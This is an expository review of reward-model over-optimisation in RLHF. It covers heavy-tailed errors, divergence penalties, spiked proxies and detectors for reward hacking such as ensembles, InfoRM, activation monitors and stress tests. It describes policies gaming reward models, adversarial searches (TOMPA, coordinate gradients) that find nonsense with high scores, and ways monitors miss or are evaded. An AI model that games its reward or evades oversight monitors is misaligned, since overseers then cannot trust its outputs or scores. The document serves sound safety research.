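Raising the threshold increasingly favours good outputs if the reward errors are normal, but erases their advantage if the errors have a t⁻² tail. With that tail, an output that needs an error of 100 to pass is almost as likely to pass as one that needs 99.

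Kwa and colleagues prove both outcomes. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average utility of accepted outputs returns to the average for all outputs. This happens because an accepted output almost always scores highly through an enormous error, which is more likely than a moderately large error combined with a moderately large utility. If the error tail falls faster than any exponential and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of accepted outputs grows without limit.

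El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach similar conclusions by studying whether the measure and the goal still correlate among the top-scoring options. In most of their results, they also assume that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normal, the correlation shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation eventually becomes exactly zero, and further selection neither helps nor harms. When the error follows a power law whose tail falls faster than t⁻², the correlation becomes negative. With a tail of exactly t⁻², the error has infinite variance and the correlation is undefined, but stricter selection still lowers the average goal value among accepted options. It falls from 0.61 at a threshold of 2 to 0.52 at 10, and then approaches 0.5, the average for all options.

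They turn the power-law case into a rule of thumb. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between measure and goal, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The theorem behind the rule assumes very small errors, so the figure for 0.9 is a rough guide at best. Still, a high correlation on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that the measure tracks the goal for the top-scoring output of 1,000.

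A simulation by Kwa and colleagues illustrates the same point. They drew utility and error independently, usually with twice as much spread in utility as in error, and used their sum as the proxy. They then chose the sample with the highest proxy value from up to 65,536 samples. With normal errors, average utility rose throughout as the number of samples increased. With heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student-t), it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six cases and then declined. The correlation between proxy and utility was about 0.89 in all of these cases, so it could not be used to predict which ones would decline.

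### When errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error has light tails and is independent of utility, the best policy under a KL penalty shifts probability towards high utility as much as it would without the error. With a penalty of weight β, this policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). Since U = V + X, this factor is the product of e^(V/β), which depends only on utility, and e^(X/β), which depends only on error. If utility is normal with variance 1, average utility rises by 1/β, so weakening the penalty always increases it.

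The theorem is stated for light tails in general, but its argument needs error tails that fall faster than any exponential. With an exponential tail, as the earlier arithmetic showed, each extra unit of average error requires at most about one more nat of KL divergence. If β is 1 or less, the policy can then raise its penalised score without limit by increasing the error alone, so no best policy exists.

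Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 if utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of utility, and neither utility nor error has a heavy tail. But a very high score almost always comes from the noisy range, so strong selection cannot raise utility beyond 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because outputs at the top of the noisy range need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score.) If the noisy range ran from −2 to −1 instead, strong selection would bring utility to −1, which is worse than not selecting at all.

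El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme version in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is lowest. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of the goal then falls towards minus infinity.

Dependence between the error and the true reward may explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested, and light-tailed independent errors should not cause a fall. They suggest that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also mention other possibilities, such as that OpenAI's reward models have heavier tails than the open ones they could examine. Nobody has separated these explanations, so a light tail is not enough to show that a proxy is safe to optimise.

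### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also generated 16,000 short texts with Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling. The Llama texts are the more relevant sample, because the theorems concern the tail under the starting policy and developers don't start from a policy that generates random tokens.

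The tails were judged with a quantile plot and the Hill estimator. The quantile plot sets the sorted rewards against those expected from a reference distribution, and a heavy upper tail bends away from the straight line that a match would give. The Hill estimator is the average of log(reward/cutoff) over the rewards above a chosen cutoff. For a power law, it should settle near a constant as the cutoff changes, and for a t⁻² tail that constant is 0.5.

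The small model's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's rewards for the chat model's texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to interpret. One extreme value suggested a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 for the highest rewards but fluctuated at lower ones. The researchers judged these results consistent with a light tail.

Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for them directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method developed for breaking chatbots' safeguards, which repeatedly changes tokens in a sequence to raise a chosen score. After 1,000 rounds on sequences of 133 tokens, the best reward was only 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model's texts. The chat model would almost never write the winning sequence, whose log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that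 produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of

0.01 · [log(0.01) + 1,340] ≈ 13.4 nats

and would gain only 0.026 in average reward. For the same divergence, a developer could select the top one in about 630,000 of the chat model's own outputs, which should raise the reward far more. The search therefore found nothing like the cheap extremes in the t⁻² example.

This is useful evidence about Starling, but it doesn't establish the shape of the model's tail. Suppose one output in a million belongs to a separate group with enormous errors. A sample of 16,000 has a 98% chance of missing the group, and the sampled rewards could show no sign of it. It would take about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such output. Any method that extrapolates from the largest observed values, including methods for forecasting rare failures, has to assume that the tail keeps its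 shape beyond them. The direct search partly addresses this problem, but it may miss high-reward sequences that a stronger search would find.

Strictly speaking, the tail cannot be heavy, because a model that reads a limited number of tokens has a finite set of possible inputs, so its rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to its maximum. A developer needs to know how large the reward can get and how easily a policy can reach those values.

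The researchers could measure the rewards but not the errors. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it, because utility and error could both have heavy tails that cancel out. The researchers consider this unlikely.

### Newer measurements and a stricter penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore had to create heavier tails to study them, which they did by raising each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result and used a stronger reward model as the gold model. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

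The power transformation changes the sizes of the rewards but not their order, so it affects reinforcement learning but not best-of-n sampling. Clipping the rewards stops a few outputs from dominating the average, but it can't correct the order by moving a bad output below a good one.

Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. For order 2 it is

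D₂(new ‖ start) = log Σ new(y)² / start(y)

In the example with 0.1% of outputs beyond 1,000,000, the KL divergence is 0.02, but D₂ is log(0.998 + 10⁶), or about 13.8. D₂ stays at 13.8 in the other two rows of that table, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. An investigator who computed both would notice that a few outputs had become far more common.

A limit on Rényi divergence provably also limits the average reward if the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. This condition includes many heavy tails but excludes power laws. With a t⁻² tail, a policy can still raise the average reward without bound under an order-2 limit by spreading its shift over many thresholds, although a higher-order limit would prevent this.

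In their experiments, gold scores typically rose and then levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, and the researchers gave every penalty the same weight, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than its different shape.

They also tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model with no artificial tail. Following an attack called TOMPA, they trained a small model to write token sequences that this reward model scores highly, even if the sequences are nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and scores from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Order-2 and order-4 penalties reduced both effects.

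This shows that an attack can find abnormally high rewards in a modern reward model, but not that the model is heavy-tailed in the theorems' sense. An exponential distribution also has a heavier tail than a normal one, yet it is not heavy-tailed in that sense. The measured rewards also came from a policy already trained on the attack, whereas the theorems depend on the policy before training.

### Passing a sampled test with a thin spike

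A bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail, but it can still have a disastrous maximum that a test is unlikely to sample. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a paper from Dovetail Research, study an agent that must pass an agreement test before it optimises the world. Let f be the value that people assign to each state of the world and g the value that the agent assigns. Both are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The agent passes if

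P(|g(x) − f(x)| > α) < β

for a state x drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The tester may set the tolerance α and the permitted disagreement rate β as low as they like, provided that both are above zero.

The model covers any optimisation method that eventually concentrates on the states the agent values most. The agent's values, g, are catastrophic if every such method drives the average of f to its minimum as optimising power grows without limit. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f, α and β, some catastrophic g passes the test.

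The proof builds such a function from a copy of f. It first trims the extreme values by less than α, so that nothing in the copy reaches 1. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to exactly 1 at a state where f is 0, so the state the agent most prefers is now the worst one for people. A second spike, down to 0, restores the full range. The two functions differ by more than α only inside the spikes, which can be narrow enough to keep the disagreement rate below β.

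For example, let the state be a number x between 0 and 1, with f(x) = x. The proxy g follows f but levels off at 0.99, except for a spike of width 0.0001 at x = 0. A test on 1,000 random states has a 90% chance of missing this spike. Suppose optimisation weights each state by e^(k·g(x)), where k is the optimising power.

| Optimising power k | Average proxy value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
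| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.83 |
| 1,200 | 0.995 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

Up to k = 500 the proxy looks excellent. During the collapse that follows, the proxy value rises by only 0.01, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see almost no sign of it.

In this case a KL limit would have helped, unlike in the heavy-tailed example. The divergence is about 4 nats at k = 500 and about 17 at k = 5,000. Cross and colleagues favour limiting optimisation with quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options. Choosing from the top 1% makes any state at most 100 times likelier, so the spike would be chosen at most 1% of the time.

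Cross and colleagues prove related results for two other tests. If a world has finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a single disagreement between the agent and people is enough for catastrophe. Their example is a railway junction with four settings. The agent agrees with people about three of them but values most the fourth, which causes a crash.

The other test requires the agent to care about everything that people care about, though it may weigh those things differently. If people value 2a + b, the agent values a + 2b, and a and b must add up to 10, the agent chooses a = 0 and b = 10. People then get a value of 10 when they could have had 20. An agent that passes this test may choose any option on the frontier, where improving one quantity means giving up some of another, so the worst outcome is the frontier option that people like least.

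### How likely is a spike?

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe their spiked function as "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies will be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophic proxy would require knowing how often training produces each possible function. They considered assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but changing the language used to measure simplicity can produce almost any estimate.

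The caveat should be taken seriously because the theorem allows unlimited optimising power, and finding a narrow spike may take a great deal of it. In a world with 100 dimensions, a spike of radius 0.1 fills about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the space. Random sampling would never find it, although a method that follows slopes might if it started close enough. However, the TOMPA attack found nonsense that a real reward model scores very highly, which is at least similar to a spike. Kwa and colleagues' search of Starling found no comparable reward, so the frequency of such errors probably varies between models and search methods.

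Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion from earlier formal results on Goodhart's law. They argue that developers cannot characterise the gap between proxy and intention, and so cannot predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. In their view, severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, so general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimisation.

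The first part of this argument is well supported where developers have only proxy scores and a sampled test. But a severe failure is not the default just because developers cannot rule it out, and none of the theorems establishes how common such failures are. Developers may also have more information than Maier and colleagues assume. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule gives a guarantee in advance if developers know an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, and true scores collected during training can reveal a decline soon after it begins.

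A small bound on the error at every state would rule out spikes. If g never differed from f by more than 0.02, the state g scores highest would be worth at least 0.96 to people, because the best state is worth 1 and g could underrate it by at most 0.02 and overrate the other by at most 0.02. A random sample cannot establish such a bound, because it may miss a state that violates it. Searching for high-scoring outputs is a better use of the same effort, provided that someone then checks their true value.

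## Warning signs when the true reward cannot be measured

When researchers cannot measure the true reward, they look for measurable quantities that change as it falls. Between 2022 and 2024, they tested the distance between a policy and a trusted one, disagreement among several reward models, and the appearance of outliers inside a reward model.

### Sudden drops in simulated environments

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) presents four simulated environments with nine flawed proxies. In one, autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. In the others, a policy sets social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies give the wrong weight to a correct goal. Others replace the goal with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting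 time, or measure the goal in only part of the environment.

The researchers made the policies more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and recorded both the proxy and true rewards. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four cases. On a road with an on-ramp, for example, small networks merged their cars by slightly slowing the highway traffic, while larger ones blocked the ramp, as the cars in Laidlaw and colleagues' example did. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given little warning of this change.

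Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would usually have given no warning either. Over 30 runs of each policy, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in every environment except the on-ramp with the speed proxy.

Whether a policy has got worse also depends on what the researchers choose as the true reward. In the diabetes simulator, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues used the patient's expected cost as the true reward, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The larger networks scored worse on this measure, though a doctor might reasonably prefer them.

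### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues then set a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets one trusted policy, a fairly small network whose true reward people have found acceptable, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without knowing their true rewards. One of the researchers had labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the team left out ambiguous cases. This left 74 policies, of which 38 were problematic.

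Their detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular steps to compare two sets of action probabilities. P is what the unknown policy would do in that situation, and Q is what the trusted policy would do. One measure of the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite and has the same value whichever distribution comes first. Hellinger distance, the other measure, compares the square roots of the probabilities. The detector then takes either the mean distance between the two distributions over the run or the range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest.

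In the table, AUROC is the chance that a random problematic policy scores higher than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. F-1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at the threshold that makes it highest. The last column shows the F-1 from flagging every policy.

| Task | Problematic policies | AUROC, mean Jensen–Shannon | AUROC, range of Hellinger | Best F-1 of any detector | F-1 from flagging all |
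|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| On-ramp, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| On-ramp, speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% | 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% | 0.923 | 0.632 |

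No detector worked on every task. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence performed close to chance in two tasks, including the one where large networks stopped cars on the ramp. The range of Hellinger distances did much better in both but did poorly where the mean had done well. An investigator without labelled policies would not know which detector to trust. The F-1 scores look better than the AUROCs partly because problematic policies were common. In the first task, no detector had a higher F-1 score than flagging every policy would. The samples are also small. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies make 21 pairs, so reordering one pair changes the AUROC by almost 5 percentage points.

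The method relies on bad policies acting differently from the trusted one and good policies acting like it. But a policy that training has really improved will also act differently. Suppose the trusted policy is equally likely to brake or accelerate. A policy that brakes 90% of the time and one that accelerates 90% of the time are both at a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.10 from it, even if one prevents a crash and the other causes it. False alarms are especially likely in Polynomaly because its trusted policies are deliberately mediocre, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

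The detector can also miss a rare but disastrous action. In the traffic tasks, it compared actions only at every tenth step of a 270-step run. If a policy departs from the trusted one at a single step, there is a 90% chance that the detector skips that step. Even if it compares that step, the mean spreads the gap over all 27 comparisons, which makes it 27 times smaller. The range keeps the gap at full size, which may be why it did better where policies differed only in certain situations.

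Adding the distance to the training objective creates another problem, because the policy learns to score well on the detector. Pan and colleagues warn that detectors used this way must withstand deliberate optimisation. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) disputes that staying close to a reference policy is safer. It reports that in reasoning models, conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking once training continues on the model's new outputs.

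### Disagreement among reward models

A developer who has no trusted policy can train several reward models on the same preferences and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues. They trained five proxy reward models on identical data with different random seeds, then combined the scores in several ways. If R₁ to R_k are the scores of one response and R̄ is their mean, the two cautious rules are

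Worst case: R = min(R₁, …, R_k)

Variance-penalised: R = R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (R_i − R̄)²

The worst-case rule uses only the lowest score. The variance-penalised rule subtracts more when the reward models disagree more, and λ sets how much. The table applies both rules, with λ = 0.5, to invented scores for four responses.

| Response | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
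|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B, overrated by one model | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| C, good but unfamiliar | 4 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D, overrated by all | 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

The mean ranks B above A because one model's mistake outweighs four correct scores, and both cautious rules fix this. They also raise a false alarm by ranking C below A, although C is truly better. Nothing in the scores suggests that D is bad, and all three methods rank it first.

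Coste and colleagues ran every experiment twice, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels deliberately made wrong, which is roughly the rate at which human labellers disagree. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule over-optimised in either condition, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so the absence of a decline in gold score is the more reliable result.

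With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which substantially reduced performance.

The variance can also serve as a warning sign during training. When PPO optimised the mean, the variance almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and then rose about 2.5-fold, so a fixed threshold chosen on clean labels might trigger a warning before training had done any harm. When PPO optimised the variance-penalised score, the variance rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. But once training penalises disagreement, low disagreement is weaker evidence of quality, because the policy has learned to produce responses on which the reward models agree.

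The worst-case rule also has a problem if one reward model scores everything ten points lower than the others. That model would always supply the minimum, even though only the gaps between its scores matter. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in each preference pair close to zero.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

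Eisenstein and colleagues gave ensembles a harder test with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. They could then compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with the kind Coste and colleagues used, whose members share pretraining and so take less compute to produce.

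On ordinary test data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including about responses that models with different pretraining scored much lower.

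Ensembles were more useful when their members varied more. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, responses chosen by single reward models beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with different pretraining. A larger reward model judged these comparisons. Because it was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not. PaLM 2 found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse, so the larger reward model had probably made some of the same mistakes as the smaller ones.

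Even the varied ensembles missed some reward hacks completely. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward models all gave higher scores to these changes, so checking for disagreement between them gave no warning.

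A short calculation shows how misleading a shared error can be. Suppose each of k reward models has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. Then

expected variance among the scores = σ² (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

variance of the mean score's error = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With five models and independent errors, the disagreement is 0.8σ² and the variance of the ensemble's error is 0.2σ². If the correlation ρ between errors is 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.08σ², a tenth of its former value, while the error variance rises to 0.92σ², more than four times its former value. Adding more models does not help much, because the error variance cannot fall below ρσ².

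The type of labelling error probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the mistakes had no pattern for every reward model to learn. When people's preferences follow a pattern, such as a mild liking for longer answers, every member of an ensemble can learn and exaggerate it. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. A heavily optimised policy produces text that is far from that data.

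*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) supports this caution, noting that evaluators with different seeds, or even different models, may still make the same errors on the outputs that optimisation finds. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

Other researchers have tried to measure uncertainty without an ensemble, partly because running several large reward models throughout training takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* (2026) surveys alternatives, including models that output both a mean reward and a variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes predicting a full distribution of rewards and using a formula to calculate a cautious score from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of each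 uncertainty range from errors on held-out examples, and feeds the result into GRPO training. Standard conformal guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less true as optimisation proceeds. None of these methods removes a bias that runs through all the preference data.

### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model computes many internal numbers, called activations, before it produces a score. Two responses with the same score may have very different activations. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward model designed so that over-optimised responses stand out in its activations.

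InfoRM first turns each response into a compact internal code, S, and then calculates the reward from that code alone. If X is the text and Y records which response the labeller preferred, training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In this arrangement, called an information bottleneck, the first term rewards a code that predicts preferences. The second penalises whatever else the code retains about the text, and β sets the strength of that penalty. For example, labellers may prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long. Ideally the code would keep the detail and discard the length, so padding an answer would no longer raise its reward.

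Neither term can be calculated exactly for real text, so the researchers optimised a lower bound. The model learns to predict preferences from codes with random noise added, while a KL penalty keeps the distribution of each code close to a standard normal distribution. The code then keeps only the details of the text that improve prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

To monitor training, Miao and colleagues collect codes for responses from the starting policy and the current one. They group the current policy's codes into clusters, find each cluster's centre, and measure the distance d from that centre to the nearest code from the starting policy. The Cluster Separation Index is

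CSI = Σ (number of responses in the cluster) × d

with the sum over all clusters. Suppose 1,000 responses form a single cluster at a distance of 0.1. The index is 100. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, it rises to 590. The same value would result if all 1,000 responses shifted by 0.59, so the index alone cannot separate a few bizarre responses from a modest change in everything. It also grows with the number of responses, so investigators have to use samples of equal size.

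In their main experiment, Miao and colleagues trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters against an ordinary reward model, then passed its responses through InfoRM to monitor them. The index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. When they trained the chatbot against InfoRM itself, the index remained much lower. They found matching jumps and outliers with prompts from 16 datasets.

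To check whether the outliers were over-optimised, the researchers used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's outputs. They asked it to look for excessive caution, answers that missed the user's intent, and meaningless repetition. In plots of the codes, most of the responses that GPT-4 flagged lay far from the starting policy's responses. This is good evidence that the method detects these familiar problems, but weaker evidence that it detects problems that nobody had described to GPT-4 or that GPT-4 itself would overlook.

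InfoRM relies on good responses having codes similar to those of the starting policy's responses, but genuinely better responses may not. If a chatbot that used to give bare answers learns to write careful worked solutions, those solutions could form a new, distant cluster and raise a false alarm. In the published plots, normal responses after training stayed close to the old ones, so moderate improvement need not trigger the index.

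This indicator misses some faults partly because of the bottleneck. If labellers failed to notice false claims, a code trained on their choices is unlikely to record whether a claim is false. A fluent false claim could then have much the same code as a fluent true one. The indicator would also miss faults that the starting policy already had, because it compares outputs with that policy's.

The shift towards lists shows how the three signals can differ. If lists made up 8% of the starting policy's answers and now make up 50%, the KL divergence between the two policies must be at least 0.61 nats. A distance detector would register a large change, but not whether users welcomed the lists. An ensemble whose members all score lists highly would give no warning. InfoRM's index might give none either, because each new list could lie close to one of the old ones. Outlier methods are good at finding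 new kinds of response, but they can miss a familiar kind that becomes much more common.

### Newer detectors built on activations and gradients

Miao's group replaced the index a year later. In Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the distance of a code s from the starting policy's codes is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

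where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the starting policy's codes. This measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose codes have two independent components with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first gives D = 0.5, which is unremarkable, while the same shift in the second gives D = 5. If the codes follow a bell curve, D² has a known distribution, and the detector flags a response when the chance of such a large distance is below 1%. With two components, the cutoff is about D = 3.03.

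With ordinary reward models, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The experiments covered 15 datasets and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 again identified the hacks. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations did not reliably correspond to hacking, so a developer cannot simply apply the test to an existing reward model.

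With a 1% cutoff, about 1% of normal responses will be flagged. If 1% of responses are hacks and the detector catches them all, about half of the flagged responses will be false alarms. In practice, more normal responses may be flagged, because the researchers remove unusual starting responses to bring the rest closer to a bell curve, which narrows the range that counts as normal. The method is therefore better suited to tracking a rise in the share of flagged responses than to judging single responses.

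Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a training penalty. On prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 compared a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with InfoRM against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The InfoRM policy won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, it lost 27.1% and won a larger share. As with Pan's detectors, a policy trained to keep this distance small may learn hacks that do not increase it, so a developer would need a separate signal to monitor the policy.

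Researchers have also monitored the policy's internal activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability of hacking at every token while the model is still writing. The researchers trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on a published set of reward-hacking examples. They passed the activations of both versions through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over the response and flags the response if the average reaches 0.5.

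The researchers then tested it on models trained on mixtures it had not seen. The table gives F-1 scores for agreement with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

| Share of hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
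| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are high for models the monitor had not seen, but they need careful interpretation. A model that never hacks has no hacks to detect, so the ordinary F-1 for hacking would be undefined in the first row. The perfect scores there probably come from a different way of averaging. In the last row, a monitor that flags every answer may score well, as it did in Polynomaly. If 80% of a model's answers were hacks, such a monitor would get an F-1 of 0.89.

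The classifier also learned which version of the model had produced an activation, rather than whether a particular answer was a hack. It might raise a false alarm on a harmless model whose training left similar traces. Averaging can also hide short hacks. If a tenth of an answer has a hacking probability of 0.95 and the rest 0.10, the average is 0.185, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

Reading activations during generation could let a developer stop an answer partway, but the best time to check differs between models. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the warning signal was strongest early in Llama's written reasoning and late in Qwen's. Asking for step-by-step reasoning strengthened the signal in Llama and Falcon models trained on data containing 5% or 10% hacking examples, but not in the models trained only on ordinary instructions.

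*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients, which describe how the model's weights should change to make a given response more likely. The method calculates gradients for a small set of added weights, compresses them into a short list of numbers, and groups similar responses together. People inspect a few responses from each group and label the whole group based on what they find, which takes far fewer judgements than scoring every response. But if a group of 1,000 responses contains 20 hacks and someone inspects 10 responses at random, they have about an 82% chance of seeing no hacks and labelling the whole group as honest.

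## The Evaluator Stress Test

An answer can score well because of its content or because the evaluator favours some other feature, such as bullet points. An investigator can try to tell which by editing the answer and scoring it again. Stiennon and colleagues did this with summaries, making small edits to find flaws in a reward model. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use edits to decide whether a particular output exploits such a flaw. They call such exploitation "gaming".

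### Two kinds of edit

The Evaluator Stress Test (EST) begins with one output and its score. Software produces five versions that change the format but keep the content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. These edits keep the length within 5% of the original, so a preference for long answers does not affect the result. The software also produces five versions that keep the format but change the wording, by paraphrasing the text or extracting its key information.

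An automatic audit then checks that each edit preserved the meaning. One language model converts the original and edited texts into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two lists must exceed 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. A second model scores whether each text implies the other, and both scores must exceed 0.7. About 94% of the format edits and 92% of the content edits passed.

The last step compares the changes in score. If J(y) is the evaluator's score for output y, then

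Δ_fmt = J(y) − average score of the reformatted versions

Δ_cnt = J(y) − average score of the reworded versions

G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high G is supposed to mean that the score depends mostly on format. The detector flags an output when G exceeds 0.6, a threshold that the researchers chose on labelled examples to give the highest F-1. In their example of a legitimate improvement, reformatting lowered the score by 0.08 and rewording lowered it by 0.15, so G is 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35.

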